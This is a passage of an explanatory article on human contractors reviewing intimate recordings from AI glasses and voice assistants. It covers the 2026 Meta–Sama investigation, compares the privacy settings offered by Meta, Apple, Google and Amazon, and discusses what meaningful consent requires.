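The testers who came forward may not have been typical, since people who feel wronged are more likely to contact a journalist. People also forget what they have signed. But these testers had volunteered to be recorded and had signed agreements to do so. If some of them still missed the part about human reviewers, a customer who taps through a setup screen to use new glasses is even more likely to miss it. The testers' signatures also didn't establish consent for everyone at home, including the boy on the hallway floor, who was too young to make such an agreement for himself.

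### The 2026 investigation into Meta's glasses

The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published their investigation on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate moments* (2026). It concerned Sama, an outsourcing company whose staff in Nairobi labelled material for Meta from its AI glasses. The reporters spoke to more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). They also tested the glasses and reported that wearers could not turn off Meta's processing of what they sent to the assistant.

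The workers labelled images and also read transcripts to check whether the assistant had answered adequately. They told the reporters that the footage included wearers using the toilet, undressing, having sex and watching pornography. Some of it showed bank card details. One man had left his glasses recording in a bedroom, where they filmed a woman, apparently his wife, undressing. One worker doubted that the people in such videos knew they were being recorded, saying they would otherwise have stopped it.

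Meta told the BBC that it filters the data before contractors review it, as Vallance reports in *Regulator contacts Meta over workers watching intimate AI glasses videos*, but the workers said faces sometimes remained visible. A perfect face filter would have fixed only part of the problem, because people have reason to object to a stranger watching them undress even if their face is hidden.

#### How the footage could have reached Sama

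Meta says that ordinary photos and videos stay on the wearer's device, so it is unclear how reviewers came to see the material the newspapers reported. One possible explanation is accidental capture after a false activation, which UploadVR calls a "nightmare scenario" when the picture shows an intimate moment at home. This could easily explain still images. It explains video of a bedroom less well, although Live AI sessions, available in the United States and Canada, can include video clips.

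Fortune (2026) instead attributes the footage to users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. This and the Swedish finding that wearers could not turn processing off could both be true, because a product could make training on a picture optional while requiring the processing used to answer questions about it. Finding out which permission Meta relied on for the bedroom video would require matching the video to the wearer's settings on that day, and probably only Meta has those records.

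#### Meta's reply

Meta did not deny that contractors reviewed material from the glasses. In its first statement to the BBC, it said that, like other companies, it sometimes used contractors to review content people shared with Meta AI, and that its privacy policy disclosed this. After the BBC published its article, Meta added in an updated statement that media stays on the user's device "unless users choose to share" it with Meta or others.

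Meta counts asking its assistant about a photo as sharing the photo, but a wearer might think sharing means sending a picture to a friend. When the glasses activate by mistake, the wearer has not chosen to share anything in either sense.

The BBC also asked Meta about the terms that covered human review, and Meta sent a link to supplementary terms without identifying the relevant section. The BBC found a passage in Meta's British AI terms which says that review of interactions with its AI "may be automated or manual (human)". This is more than Amazon, Google or Apple customers could have found in 2019. By late April Meta went further, telling the BBC that people review AI content to improve the product, "for which we get clear user consent", according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. The passage in the terms shows that Meta disclosed the possibility of review, but not that wearers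 noticed the disclosure. The worker who thought wearers did not know they were recording had seen some evidence that they had not noticed it.

Sama would not comment on work for particular clients, but said its staff worked in secure facilities, passed background checks, received data protection training and could not take personal devices onto the production floor. The workers had described similar precautions, with cameras everywhere and no mobile phones. These rules make it harder to copy a customer's footage, and might have prevented a leak like the one from Scale AI's workers, but they don't reduce what the reviewer sees. They also help explain why the published evidence is mainly testimony, since workers without phones can't photograph their screens.

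Data protection authorities in Britain and Kenya took up the matter within weeks, Meta later changed the glasses' settings, and a US lawsuit now also covers bystanders' complaints, according to Fortune.

### Why Meta ended the Sama contract

Meta paused its work with Sama in March 2026 while it looked into the workers' claims, then ended the contract. Sama issued a formal redundancy notice on 16 April, affecting 1,108 employees in Nairobi, according to Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026). The workers had six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. The 1,108 people who lost their jobs did not necessarily all see intimate footage or speak to the newspapers.

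Sama first said in a media release that it had tried to save its work for Meta and that client programmes change over time. Meta then told the BBC that it had ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama rejected this and said that Meta had never notified it of any failure to meet operational, security or quality standards.

Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, a Kenyan workers' organisation, believes that Meta wanted to stop workers from talking about human review. He told the BBC that the standards in question were "standards of secrecy". Wambalo had spoken to workers on the glasses contract, but he is not a neutral observer. He is also a petitioner in a legal action over an earlier contract, under which Sama moderated Facebook posts for Meta. The BBC put his allegation to Meta, which had not addressed it when the BBC published its report.

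The public record does not show which account is right. The timing fits both Wambalo's explanation and Meta's, since Meta says the newspapers' report prompted it to look into Sama. Meta has not publicly said which standard Sama failed to meet. If it meant confidentiality, Meta and Wambalo may be describing the same decision, which Meta sees as protecting customers and Wambalo sees as silencing workers. Poor blurring would be a strange reason to dismiss Sama, because Meta says it filters the material before contractors see it.

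Whatever the reason the contract ended, annotators at other companies have seen more than a thousand people lose their jobs within two months of colleagues speaking to the press. Some will probably keep quiet as a result, and outsiders have few other ways to learn about this work. Human review continued after the contract ended, and Meta defended the practice in the same statement to the BBC.

### How often reviewers see intimate material

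The workers' testimony is good evidence that intimate recordings reached reviewers. The investigation interviewed more than 30 people, a large group for work of this kind, Meta confirmed the basic arrangement, and workers at Amazon, Google and Apple had described similar material years earlier. The evidence for individual episodes is weaker. The account of the bedroom video, for instance, comes from one worker, and the number of employees interviewed does not show how many had seen something similar.

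None of this testimony shows how often reviewers encounter such recordings. It may make them seem more common than they are, because journalists ask about the worst recordings and reviewers remember a naked stranger better than hundreds of supermarket shelves. It may also miss some recordings. Workers who fear for their jobs may hold things back, and someone assigned to check weather requests may never see what a colleague sees.

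An invented example shows why a worker and a company could give very different impressions of the same job. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 clips a shift for 220 shifts a year, and one clip in 10,000 is intimate:

1,000 × 220 ÷ 10,000 = 22

The reviewer sees something intimate about twice a month. If the reviewer said that this happens regularly and the company said that 99.99% of reviewed clips contain nothing intimate, both would be telling the truth. A thousand such reviewers would see 22,000 intimate clips a year. The former Siri contractor who heard personal data "occasionally" and the Guardian's source, who spoke of "countless instances", may therefore have been describing much the same work.

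Companies could replace these guesses with counts. Siri's graders had to mark whether each activation was accidental, so Apple could have calculated the share of false activations in its sample. Google's reviewers marked account numbers and passwords as sensitive, and could have marked nudity or distress in the same way. Meta could have people check a sample of filtered pictures and count the faces its software missed. No company publishes such a rate, so customers must decide whether to agree to human review without knowing how often reviewers see someone undressed. Google and Apple did not disclose even the share of recordings they reviewed until journalists had exposed the practice.

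## What the settings and consent screens ask

By the end of September 2019, Apple, Google and Amazon had announced that customers could refuse human review of their voice recordings. Apple and Google made review of audio opt-in, while Amazon made it opt-out. For its glasses in the United States, Meta withdrew a choice over voice recordings in 2025 and offered no choice over assistant captures until September 2026.

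Two settings with similar names can work very differently, so a customer needs to know what happens if they never change the setting, whether they can refuse human review without losing something they want, and whether turning the setting off affects recordings the company already has.

### Siri, Google's assistants and Alexa

Apple stopped keeping audio of Siri requests by default in August 2019. Users who want to contribute recordings can turn on "Improve Siri & Dictation", which came to iPhones that October, and only Apple's own employees, not contractors, may listen to the recordings. The opt-in covers only audio. Apple announced at the same time that it would keep using computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri, and users who objected had to turn off both Siri and dictation. If someone asks Siri to send a message about a diagnosis, the transcript contains most of the private information.

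In September 2019, Google announced that Google Assistant would keep audio only for users who turned on a voice and audio setting, and that the setting would explain that people may listen to the recordings. Existing users, including those who had already agreed, could confirm or change their choice before human review resumed. In effect, Google accepted that consent given before it disclosed human review did not cover that review.

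Gemini, Google's newer assistant, had a different default in 2025. Its main setting, "Keep Activity", covered storage, human review and AI training together, and was on for adults unless they turned it off. A separate setting for audio and for recordings from Gemini Live, a spoken conversation mode, was off by default. Once reviewers had seen a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original. Google therefore kept typed questions for improvement without asking first, though they can be just as private as recordings.

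From August 2019, Amazon let customers turn off human review in the Alexa app, but left it on by default. Until 28 March 2025, it also offered a stronger protection to owners of three Echo models in the United States who used Alexa in English. They could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker convert their speech to text on the device and send only the text to Amazon. Amazon then removed the option, telling these customers by email that its generative AI features needed the processing power of its cloud. It moved them to "Don't save recordings", under which Amazon deletes the audio after handling the request. Alexa's Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, doesn't work with that setting.

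Customers now have to trust Amazon to delete audio that it previously never received, although this change did not in itself let anyone listen to the recordings. The practical loss was small because few people ever had the option, but the change shows that a company can remove a privacy setting from a device that customers have already bought.

### Meta's change to voice recordings in April 2025

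In October 2024, Meta confirmed that it would train AI on voice commands given to its glasses unless the wearer opted out, according to PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice*. Meta removed that option the following spring, when it emailed owners to say that it would store voice recordings by default. PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025) dates the email to 29 April 2025. Wearers could no longer turn storage off and had to delete recordings themselves, according to MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025).

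The same email announced that Meta AI's use of the camera was "always enabled" unless the wearer turned off "Hey Meta", the spoken wake phrase. This meant that the assistant could take a picture when the wearer spoke to it, without the wearer first turning on a camera setting. The announcement alarmed some people more than it should have. PetaPixel points out that the glasses aren't always recording, although The Decoder's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses now record your voice by default* describes a camera that continuously monitors its surroundings.

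Meta said that users remained "in control". The Decoder lists two options, deleting saved recordings by hand and switching off voice control. It also quotes Dan Odell, a product specialist at Amazon's hardware laboratory, who said he would stop using his Meta glasses because of the change. Amazon had ended its own "Do Not Send" option a month earlier.

Deleting recordings is a poor substitute for refusing to let Meta store them, because the wearer has to keep remembering to do it and a reviewer may already have listened. Wearers can delete recordings one by one or all at once from a log in the Meta AI app, according to Engadget, which warns that they will probably be surprised by how many there are. Someone who cleared the log every Sunday would still leave up to a week of recordings available for review.

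Meta's other products make it hard to argue that the assistant needs this arrangement. Under the same American voice notice, owners of Ray-Ban Stories, an older model without Meta AI, can turn storage off and keep using voice controls. People can also talk to Meta AI on Meta's virtual reality headsets, where human review of stored conversations depends on the user's settings, according to a supplemental privacy policy in effect since 21 October 2025 (Meta, 2025). The corresponding passage for glasses offers only access and deletion. Meta could ask more wearers to contribute and still let them decline, even if it needs more recordings from glasses, as it might argue, because people use them in noisier places and with a wider range of speech.

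#### Other countries

Meta's Canadian voice notice has the same default as the American one, but European wearers have more control. Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data* quotes the Swedish newspapers that investigated the glasses in February 2026, which found that Meta could save voice recordings for improvement or training only if the user actively agreed. In August 2026 Engadget confirmed that people in the European Union could still refuse storage, which it attributed to stricter privacy law.

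India's position is harder to establish. Meta's Indian notice gives wearers one switch for audio and another for transcripts, and turning transcripts off also stops Meta from storing audio. The notice took effect on 22 July 2025, the same day as the American and Canadian notices, so it is not simply an outdated page left online. Unlike the American notice, it has a rule for lending the glasses. The owner may let someone else use voice controls through the owner's account only if that person has enabled them on their own account or the owner is their legal representative.

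But the Indian notice is about "voice controls". It mentions Meta AI only to explain that some commands from United States residents go to it, although the Canadian notice of the same date describes Meta AI for Canadians too. The Indian notice's passage on switching storage off also closely matches the American terms for Ray-Ban Stories. Meta probably adapted the notice from text for an older product and added some local rules. The notice is therefore weak evidence that an Indian wearer can stop Meta from storing questions put to Meta AI.

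### Assistant captures before September 2026

For nearly two years after Meta confirmed that it trained AI on pictures that wearers of its glasses asked about, wearers had no setting to prevent this and could refuse only by not asking about anything in view. Under Meta's October 2025 policy, when someone uses Meta AI on the glasses, Meta may use their photos, videos and voice recordings to improve its products, including "the models that power" the assistant.

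That was a serious drawback for some people. Meta promotes the glasses to people who are blind or have low vision, who may need the assistant to read a letter or find a door. In August 2026, Engadget advised them to avoid using AI features with documents that contain personal details, which may be the documents a blind person most needs help with.

The glasses had other privacy settings, so the missing one was easy to overlook. EFF, an American digital rights group, advised owners to stop sharing "additional data" and to turn off cloud media, the setting that sends gallery photos to Meta's servers. Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses* recommended both steps, as well as turning off "Hey Meta" to prevent accidental activations. A wearer who followed all this advice could still start the assistant from the touchpad and ask about a picture. Meta could then store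 the picture, show it to a contractor and train on it.

The first time a wearer turns on cloud media, the app shows additional information and asks for confirmation, according to Meta's help page. Meta required no comparable step for an assistant capture, which it could use for training.

A gallery photo can also become an assistant capture. Meta's instructions for asking about surroundings explain that a wearer can take an ordinary photo and then, within a few seconds, say "Hey Meta" and ask a question about it or, in one example, request a funny caption for a picture of a dog chasing its tail. The photo was private when the wearer took it, but any such request brings it under the policy for Meta AI. The instructions explain that the glasses send the photo to Meta's cloud "to be processed with AI", but don't mention human review or AI training.

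### "Store visual data from AI experiences"

In September 2026, Meta first gave wearers a way to ask about their surroundings without contributing the pictures. When the new setting, "Store visual data from AI experiences", is turned off, Meta does not store assistant captures, let people view them, or use them to train AI or improve products, according to The News International's report on Meta's help page. The only drawback Meta identifies is that visual reminders may be less available. For instance, a reminder about where the wearer parked may depend on a stored picture of the car park.

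If the assistant can answer nearly every question without keeping the picture, it is hard to see why wearers had to accept storage before. Meta may have needed time to separate the systems that answer questions from those that collect training data, but it had been training on these pictures since at least October 2024 and introduced the setting seven months after the Swedish investigation.

#### The default

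The setting appears to be on unless the wearer turns it off. On 24 September, Bell (2026), in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*, described the change as one that applies "if you opt out". Six weeks later, Komando (2026), in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*, urged owners to switch the setting off that day, which suggests it was on by default. Neither is Meta's own statement of the default. The News International reports that wearers can also make the choice during initial setup or when a notification in the app prompts them. If the setup screen makes new owners choose between two equally prominent buttons, they will have made an active choice. Someone who bought the glasses in 2024 and ignores notifications won't have made one, and Meta will probably go on storing their pictures.

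Komando tells owners to find the setting by taking the glasses out of their case so that they connect, opening the glasses' settings in the Meta AI app and choosing "Meta AI" under "Experiences". The controls for cloud media, additional data and the voice log are all in a different section, "Glasses privacy", so an owner who checks every item there could think that there was nothing left to turn off.

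#### What the setting leaves out

The setting applies only to later pictures, so opting out in September 2026 did not affect those Meta already held. Sunglass Hut's guide for shop staff says customers can delete their Live AI session history in the app, but they have to do that separately.

The setting also does not cover voice recordings. In the United States, Meta still stores the spoken question "what does this letter say?" and its transcript, even if it no longer keeps the picture of the letter. If the wearer reads part of the letter aloud, or someone nearby comments on it, Meta may store that as well. The setting does not apply to pictures that people send to Meta AI through Messenger or Instagram, so the same photograph can have different permissions depending on which app the wearer uses. It also does not cover metadata, which includes camera exposure details and AI-written descriptions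 of images.

One switch also controls storage, human review and AI training, so a wearer can't allow training and refuse review. *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (Bell, 2026) presents the setting as a way to stop training that also affects whether workers can review photos and videos. The switch is better than no choice, but it still bundles consent to all three uses.

### Whether Meta's users had opted in

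After the Swedish investigation, some American and European coverage described the footage as coming from people who had opted in. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* describes a policy that lets Meta's systems process footage from "users who opt into sharing data for AI training purposes". Gioino's *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Fortune, 2026) gives a similar account. Both seem to conflict with the Swedish finding that wearers could not turn off the assistant's processing.

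Meta's documents mostly support the Swedish account. During setup, the wearer can opt in to sharing "Additional Data" for product improvement, such as how often they use the glasses and how well the glasses perform. According to Meta's help page, this choice "does not include the photos and videos captured by your glasses". Pixel Envy noted the exclusion in March 2026 and remarked that one would expect the setup question to cover permission for such footage. That expectation is understandable, since "additional data to improve Meta products" sounds as if it would include pictures.

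Meta explicitly asked wearers about usage statistics but not about assistant captures, which can include pictures of their homes. A wearer could therefore decline to share Additional Data, reasonably believe that they had refused AI training, and still have their assistant captures reviewed and used for training.

The position changed several times, so whether a wearer had a choice depends on the date and place:

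- In October 2024, wearers could opt out of voice storage. They could keep pictures out of training only by not asking the assistant about them.
- From late April 2025, wearers in the United States could no longer refuse voice storage. They still had no setting for assistant captures.
- In February 2026, when the Swedish newspapers published their investigation, European wearers had an opt-in for voice storage but no way to refuse the processing of assistant captures.
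- Since late September 2026, wearers have been able to opt out of storage, review and training for assistant captures. In the United States they still can't refuse voice storage.

The workers in Nairobi described footage from before September 2026. If it came from ordinary customers using the assistant, those customers had accepted Meta's terms and then used the product, without separately opting in to review of their pictures. People whom Meta had recruited to record for research would normally have signed a separate agreement.

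Sunglass Hut's guide gives 27 May 2026 as the date Meta starts using Europeans' interactions with Meta AI to improve its AI. The year may be a mistake, since Meta began training on Europeans' public posts on 27 May 2025. The guide also refers to notifications that users in the European Union will see, but a notification can tell people about a use without asking them to agree to it.

### Newer glasses and audio pendants

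In November 2026, Google promised not to train AI on images that wearers of its new glasses show to Gemini. This is stronger than Meta's September setting because it protects wearers who never open the settings. But a promise about training does not by itself rule out human review, so a wearer who mainly objects to strangers seeing the picture needs a separate assurance.

Samsung's glasses were not yet on sale in early December 2026. Komando expected them to reach American shops in the middle of the month, with frames by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, a front camera and Google's Gemini built in. Buyers will have to check whether Google's promise applies to a Samsung-branded product, and which company holds the recordings. Samsung and Google may each ask for permission during setup, and refusing one may not restrict the other.

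Audio pendants record far more speech than glasses do, so their defaults matter at least as much. When Amazon agreed to buy Bee in July 2025, Bee's policy was not to save audio or use it for AI training. But the app kept what it had learned about the wearer from conversations, which can reveal more than any single recording. That policy predates the two devices Amazon introduced in October 2026 and may not apply to them. Friend's 2025 terms, by contrast, included consent to passive recording, voice data collection and the use of this material in AI training. Customers who only wanted a talking pendant had to accept all of this in one agreement.

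### The choices compared

The table describes settings as of the dates shown. It leaves out Samsung's glasses, which customers could not yet buy, and Friend, whose 2025 terms were a single agreement rather than separate settings.

| Product and date | If the user does nothing | Separate switches | Cost of refusing | Past recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, from 2019 | Apple keeps transcripts but no audio | One for audio, none for transcripts | Nothing for audio; Siri itself for transcripts | User can delete them |
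| Google Assistant audio, from 2019 | Google keeps no audio | One for storage and review together | No loss of basic voice commands | Stay until the user deletes them |
| Gemini app, 2025 | Google stores chats and may review them and train on them | One for all three uses, another for audio | Saved chat history | Google may keep reviewed chats |
| Alexa, from March 2025 | Amazon stores audio and may review it | One for storage, one for review, none for cloud processing | Voice ID, if the user refuses storage | User can delete them |
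| Meta glasses, voice, US and Canada, from 2025 | Meta stores audio and may review it and train on it | None | Voice control | User can delete them |
| Meta glasses, voice, EU, 2026 | Meta stores no audio for improvement | Storage is a separate choice | Voice commands still work | User can delete them |
| Meta glasses, assistant captures, to September 2026 | Meta stores pictures and may review them and train on them | None | Questions about anything in view | No setting to change |
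| Meta glasses, assistant captures, from September 2026 | Apparently as before | One for all three uses | Some visual reminders | The setting does not reach them |
| Google's glasses, November 2026 | Google does not train on assistant captures | None needed for training | Nothing | No training to undo |
| Bee, July 2025 | Bee keeps no audio and does not train on it | None needed for audio | Nothing | User can delete stored data |

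Only Alexa's settings separate storage from human review, and none of these products lets a user allow AI training on a recording while refusing human review of it. Companies could offer that choice, though permission for training alone would be less useful to them than permission for both.

### "Help improve"

Apple, Amazon and Meta all describe these uses as helping to improve a product. The phrase is accurate, and a careful reader can infer from it that the company will use the recording for more than answering the request. But it also makes a commercial use of someone's recording sound like a small favour, and most people would not guess from the word "improve" that a worker might draw boxes around the furniture in their bedroom.

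The phrase is also broad. Meta's policy refers to "Meta products", which include Facebook and Instagram, though a wearer might expect a recording from glasses to improve only the glasses. Permission to "improve" could cover fixing a microphone fault, training a general-purpose model or deciding which features to build next. Someone may be happy to help with the first but not the others.

Meta's American voice notice is more informative than the phrase alone, because it mentions trained reviewers several times and explains why Meta uses them. But its example is a song command, and Amazon's is a weather request. These are probably typical of what reviewers hear, but they are also about the least private recordings the companies could have chosen. A customer who pictures a stranger listening to a song request has not really considered a stranger listening to an argument that the device recorded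 by mistake.

Meta's American and Indian notices have the same effective date but also differ in how they describe the reviewers. The American notice refers to "vetted and trained personnel", which could easily mean Meta's own staff. The Indian notice is clearer, describing them as "vetted, trained vendors and select employees". To find out about outside companies, American wearers have to read the supplemental policy, where Meta discloses that it shares voice data with "third party vendors and service providers".

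Meta explains less about its use of pictures than of voice recordings. In the supplemental policy's section on wearables, it mentions trained reviewers when discussing voice recordings, but not when discussing the use of photos and videos to improve its models. A reader who compared the two passages would reasonably conclude that people listen to the voice recordings and only software handles the pictures. To learn otherwise, they would have to read Meta's separate terms for its AI services, which mention manual review.

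The September setting has a similar weakness. Its label, "Store visual data from AI experiences", describes storage, which many people expect from any online service and may want because it sounds like a way to keep their pictures. The label leaves out human review of the pictures and AI training. A wearer who wanted to refuse either might leave the setting on without realising it was the relevant one.

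Marketing also directs attention away from human review and AI training. Meta's public page about the glasses, *Privacy, built in every pair*, covers only the light that tells other people when the wearer is recording. Sunglass Hut's guide tells shop staff to acknowledge customers' concerns honestly while "shifting the focus to photo privacy" and the light. Meta's protections are strongest for gallery photos. The guide includes an accurate answer about contractors, but a customer would have to know enough to ask about them.

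### When a question counts as sharing

In July 2026, Meta answered the question of who can see a wearer's photos and videos with "You, and only you — unless you choose to share them." A few lines later, it listed sending pictures to friends, posting them on social media and using Meta AI as ways of sharing. Wearers send or post pictures so that other people will see them, but they might use Meta AI only to identify a plant.

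Under this definition, ordinary use counts as permission, because Meta AI's policies on human review and AI training then apply to the picture. No one asks the wearer whether a contractor may look at it, yet Meta can truthfully say that it reviews only what people have chosen to share.

Meta's argument is reasonable in part. The assistant can't describe a plant without receiving a picture of it, and most wearers presumably understand that the picture goes somewhere, so in that sense they do share it. But people often share information for one purpose without permitting every other use. A customer who gives a photo shop a roll of film to develop would be surprised to find the prints in a training manual for new staff.

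The word "share" fits especially badly when the wearer speaks to the assistant and the glasses take a photo and send it. Choosing to share a photo means deciding what to do with one you already have, but here the wearer never has a private photo to decide about.

Meta had plainer wording by early September 2026. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports a statement in which Meta dropped the reference to sharing and acknowledged that it may review data from people who use Meta AI. Wearers could understand that without knowing how Meta defines sharing. For another three weeks, though, they could act on the warning only if they stopped asking the assistant about anything in view.

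## Whether an opt-in amounts to meaningful consent

A user who turns on a setting has agreed to something, but they may not have consented to a contractor looking at a picture of their kitchen. That depends on what consent requires, which doctors, lawyers and philosophers had debated for decades before smart glasses went on sale. Much of what they worked out also applies to recordings.

### What consent requires

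Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, starts from a remark by the legal scholar Heidi Hurd that consent works "moral magic". It makes acceptable what would otherwise be wrong or illegal. With a patient's consent an incision is surgery, and without it the same incision is an assault. Because so much depends on consent, writers on the subject usually ask for more than the word "yes". They disagree about details, but four conditions keep coming up:

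- The person knows what is proposed.
- The person agrees to that act in particular.
- The person can refuse without undue cost.
- The person can withdraw later.

Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. A patient who agrees to a blood test doesn't learn the gauge of the needle or who will work in the laboratory that day. Twelve pages of such details would probably make the consent worse, because the patient would stop reading.

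Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a kind of waiver. People who consent, they write, set aside certain obligations that others owe them "in controlled and specific ways". Other obligations remain. A patient releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut, but not from the duty to keep the findings confidential. This view is useful for recordings because which duties the user waived is a more precise question than whether the user consented. Someone who turns on "help improve" may well have released the company from a duty to delete the recording once the assistant has answered, but not from a duty to keep strangers from looking at it.

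Even in medicine, there is disagreement about how much a person must understand to give valid consent. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a recorded University of Oxford seminar, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argues that a patient can give valid consent without understanding the standard disclosure. His argument would support a company's claim to valid consent when customers skip the explanation on a setup screen, but much less so if the screen contained no explanation.

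Online, companies usually accept a weaker form of consent than doctors do. *Beyond Notice and Choice* describes the normal arrangement, in which the notice is a presentation of terms, typically in a privacy policy, and the choice is a click on "I agree" or simply the use of the website. In *On Notice*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2009) examined how this works in online behavioural advertising, in which companies choose adverts based on what a person has done on the web. A visitor can learn from a truthful notice that advertisers collect data, but still can't tell who will hold the data next year or what they will infer from it. Wearers of smart glasses have a similar problem at setup, when they don't yet know what the camera will photograph.

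### The argument that "improve the product" covers human review

In its reply to the Swedish investigation, quoted by Gioino, Meta said that other companies also use contractors, that the work improves the glasses, and that the privacy policy discloses it. On this view, a user who accepts the policy and agrees to help improve the product has also agreed to contractors doing that work.

The disclosure counts for something, since a customer who read Meta's AI terms could have learned about human review. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, expected only that a close reading of the privacy policy would turn up nothing explicitly ruling it out. That would be a good answer to someone who accused Meta of breaking a written promise, but it doesn't establish consent, because customers don't agree to a practice just because the policy doesn't forbid it.

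A person can agree to help improve a device without agreeing to everything that improving it involves. This holds even though some improvements need human reviewers, for example to notice that the device gave a forecast for the wrong city. If you offer to help a neighbour find a lost cat, you haven't agreed to let the neighbour search your bedroom, even if the cat turns out to be under your bed. Philosophers sometimes call consent "opaque" because agreeing to something under one description does not automatically mean agreeing to its consequences or to the same thing under other descriptions.

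Agreeing to an aim covers the means when the means are obvious enough. Someone who commissions a portrait, for example, has agreed to let the painter look at them. So Meta's argument works if ordinary users find human review obvious, which researchers can check by asking them.

The appeal to common practice also depends on what customers know, because a custom affects what people consent to only when they know about it. Diners in the United States, for example, know to expect a request for a tip. If every company in an industry does something its customers have never heard of, how common it is is no evidence of what those customers accepted.

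### Whether users expect a person to listen

The best evidence on this comes from a February 2019 survey of 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers, reported in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019). At the time, Amazon, Google and Apple all used human reviewers without the public's knowledge. Bloomberg revealed Amazon's programme about two months later. The researchers recruited the owners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, without mentioning privacy.

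Malkin and colleagues wanted people to judge real recordings instead of privacy in the abstract. They wrote a browser extension that played five recordings chosen at random from the participant's own Amazon or Google history. The researchers never received the audio. After each recording, the participant rated how acceptable various uses of it would be.

Only 48.3% of the owners knew that the companies then kept recordings indefinitely. Another 41.4% thought the companies kept them temporarily, 4.3% thought they didn't keep them at all, and the rest were unsure. A YouGov poll asked smart speaker owners an easier question, where voice commands go, and 63% correctly answered that the manufacturer stores them in its cloud. People who think a speaker doesn't keep a command after carrying it out, as 12% did in that poll, have no basis for inferring that someone might later listen to it.

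Malkin and colleagues found that the owners considered quality control by a computer program unacceptable for 15.3% of their recordings, and quality control by a human working for the company unacceptable for 31.3%. The purpose was the same in both questions, so the difference comes from having a person do the work.

The survey can also test whether "improve" covers human review. Owners found it acceptable for the company to use 74.0% of the recordings to improve the assistant's performance, functions or services. If accepting improvement meant accepting reviewers, no recording would combine a yes to improvement with a no to human review. But the two percentages are too large for that:

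74.0 + 31.3 − 100 = 5.3

If both percentages refer to the same set of recordings, the published averages show only that owners accepted improvement but rejected human review for between 5.3% and 31.3% of them.

Malkin and colleagues also asked people what they thought a company would mean if it said it used recordings to "improve the device's performance, functions, or services". Most mentioned uses such as analytics, better models and understanding different voices. Four suspected it was a euphemism for advertising. People evidently try to work out what "improve" means and reach different answers.

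Participants had to install software that could read their speaker history, which probably put off the most privacy-conscious owners, so the figures may understate objections in 2019. The figures are also old, and more people must know about human review now, because newspapers have since reported on it at all the large companies. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* reports that people were surprised by the news that Amazon employees were analysing recordings, which supports the view that most had not guessed.

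Newer studies have mostly asked about AI training, and about chatbots rather than recording devices. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a week, drawn from a nearly representative sample of 3,270 adults. Of these users, 53.8% did not know that their data could be used to improve a model, 35.8% did know, and 10.5% believed that it wasn't used this way. Most (76.5%) were not sure whether they could opt out.

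These were experienced users of a product that is obviously AI, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Knowledge may have improved since, but it would need to have improved a lot for a company to assume that buyers of glasses understand AI training, let alone know that it may involve a contractor.

Comparable figures for owners of smart glasses are hard to find. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveyed 232 wearers of camera glasses and 293 bystanders. It distinguished between whether the data will be uploaded or shared, whether AI will analyse it, and how long it will be kept. This distinction is sensible because a wearer could know the glasses use AI without knowing who else sees the pictures.

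### Whether a person watching is different in kind

People who reject the company's argument often also say that being watched by a stranger differs in kind from being processed by a machine. A reviewer can recognise a neighbour, form an opinion of someone's marriage or remember a naked body for years, while software that draws a box around a bed does none of these things. Barnes & Thornburg make the milder claim that people may judge machine analysis of their footage quite differently from review by remote contractors.

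The 2019 survey supports the milder claim better than the stronger one. For most recordings, owners did not find human review unacceptable. They objected more often to some uses that software could carry out alone. They found it unacceptable for the company to use a recording for its own promotional offers in 48.7% of cases, and for other companies' offers in 64.6%. Anyone who always ranks human review as the worst privacy harm is describing their own feelings, or perhaps those of a minority.

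In most of those recordings, the owners were also just asking for songs, changing the volume or setting timers. Answers about a stranger hearing "play some jazz" don't show how people would feel about a stranger seeing their bedroom, and presumably many more would object to pictures.

Hospital patients let strangers see them undressed, but they have usually agreed to an examination, can see who is in the room and can object when a group of students comes in. The footage in Nairobi upset people partly because the wearers did not appear to know anyone was watching. This suggests that the distinction between human review and automated use matters because it changes what people would want to be asked about, even if human review is not always worse.

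Who employs the reviewer may also matter. *Privacy and smart speakers*, a survey of British owners that distinguished seven types of privacy concern, classified contractors listening to recordings as a concern about third parties. A customer who trusts Amazon does not necessarily trust a company in another country that they have never heard of.

Even if most customers don't mind human review of their recordings, they cannot consent for those who object. If a fifth of customers would refuse, a company that has never asked them doesn't have their agreement.

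### How much a "yes" depends on the default

Some of the clearest experiments on consent concern website cookies. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (*(Un)informed Consent*, 2019) showed different cookie notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019 and recorded what they clicked. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment, so they behaved as they normally would.

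In one experiment, some visitors saw a cookie notice with an already ticked box for each category, such as analytics or marketing. Of the 1,380 who made a decision, 83.55% accepted everything. Other visitors saw the same notice with the boxes empty, and two of the 1,239 who decided (0.16%) accepted everything.

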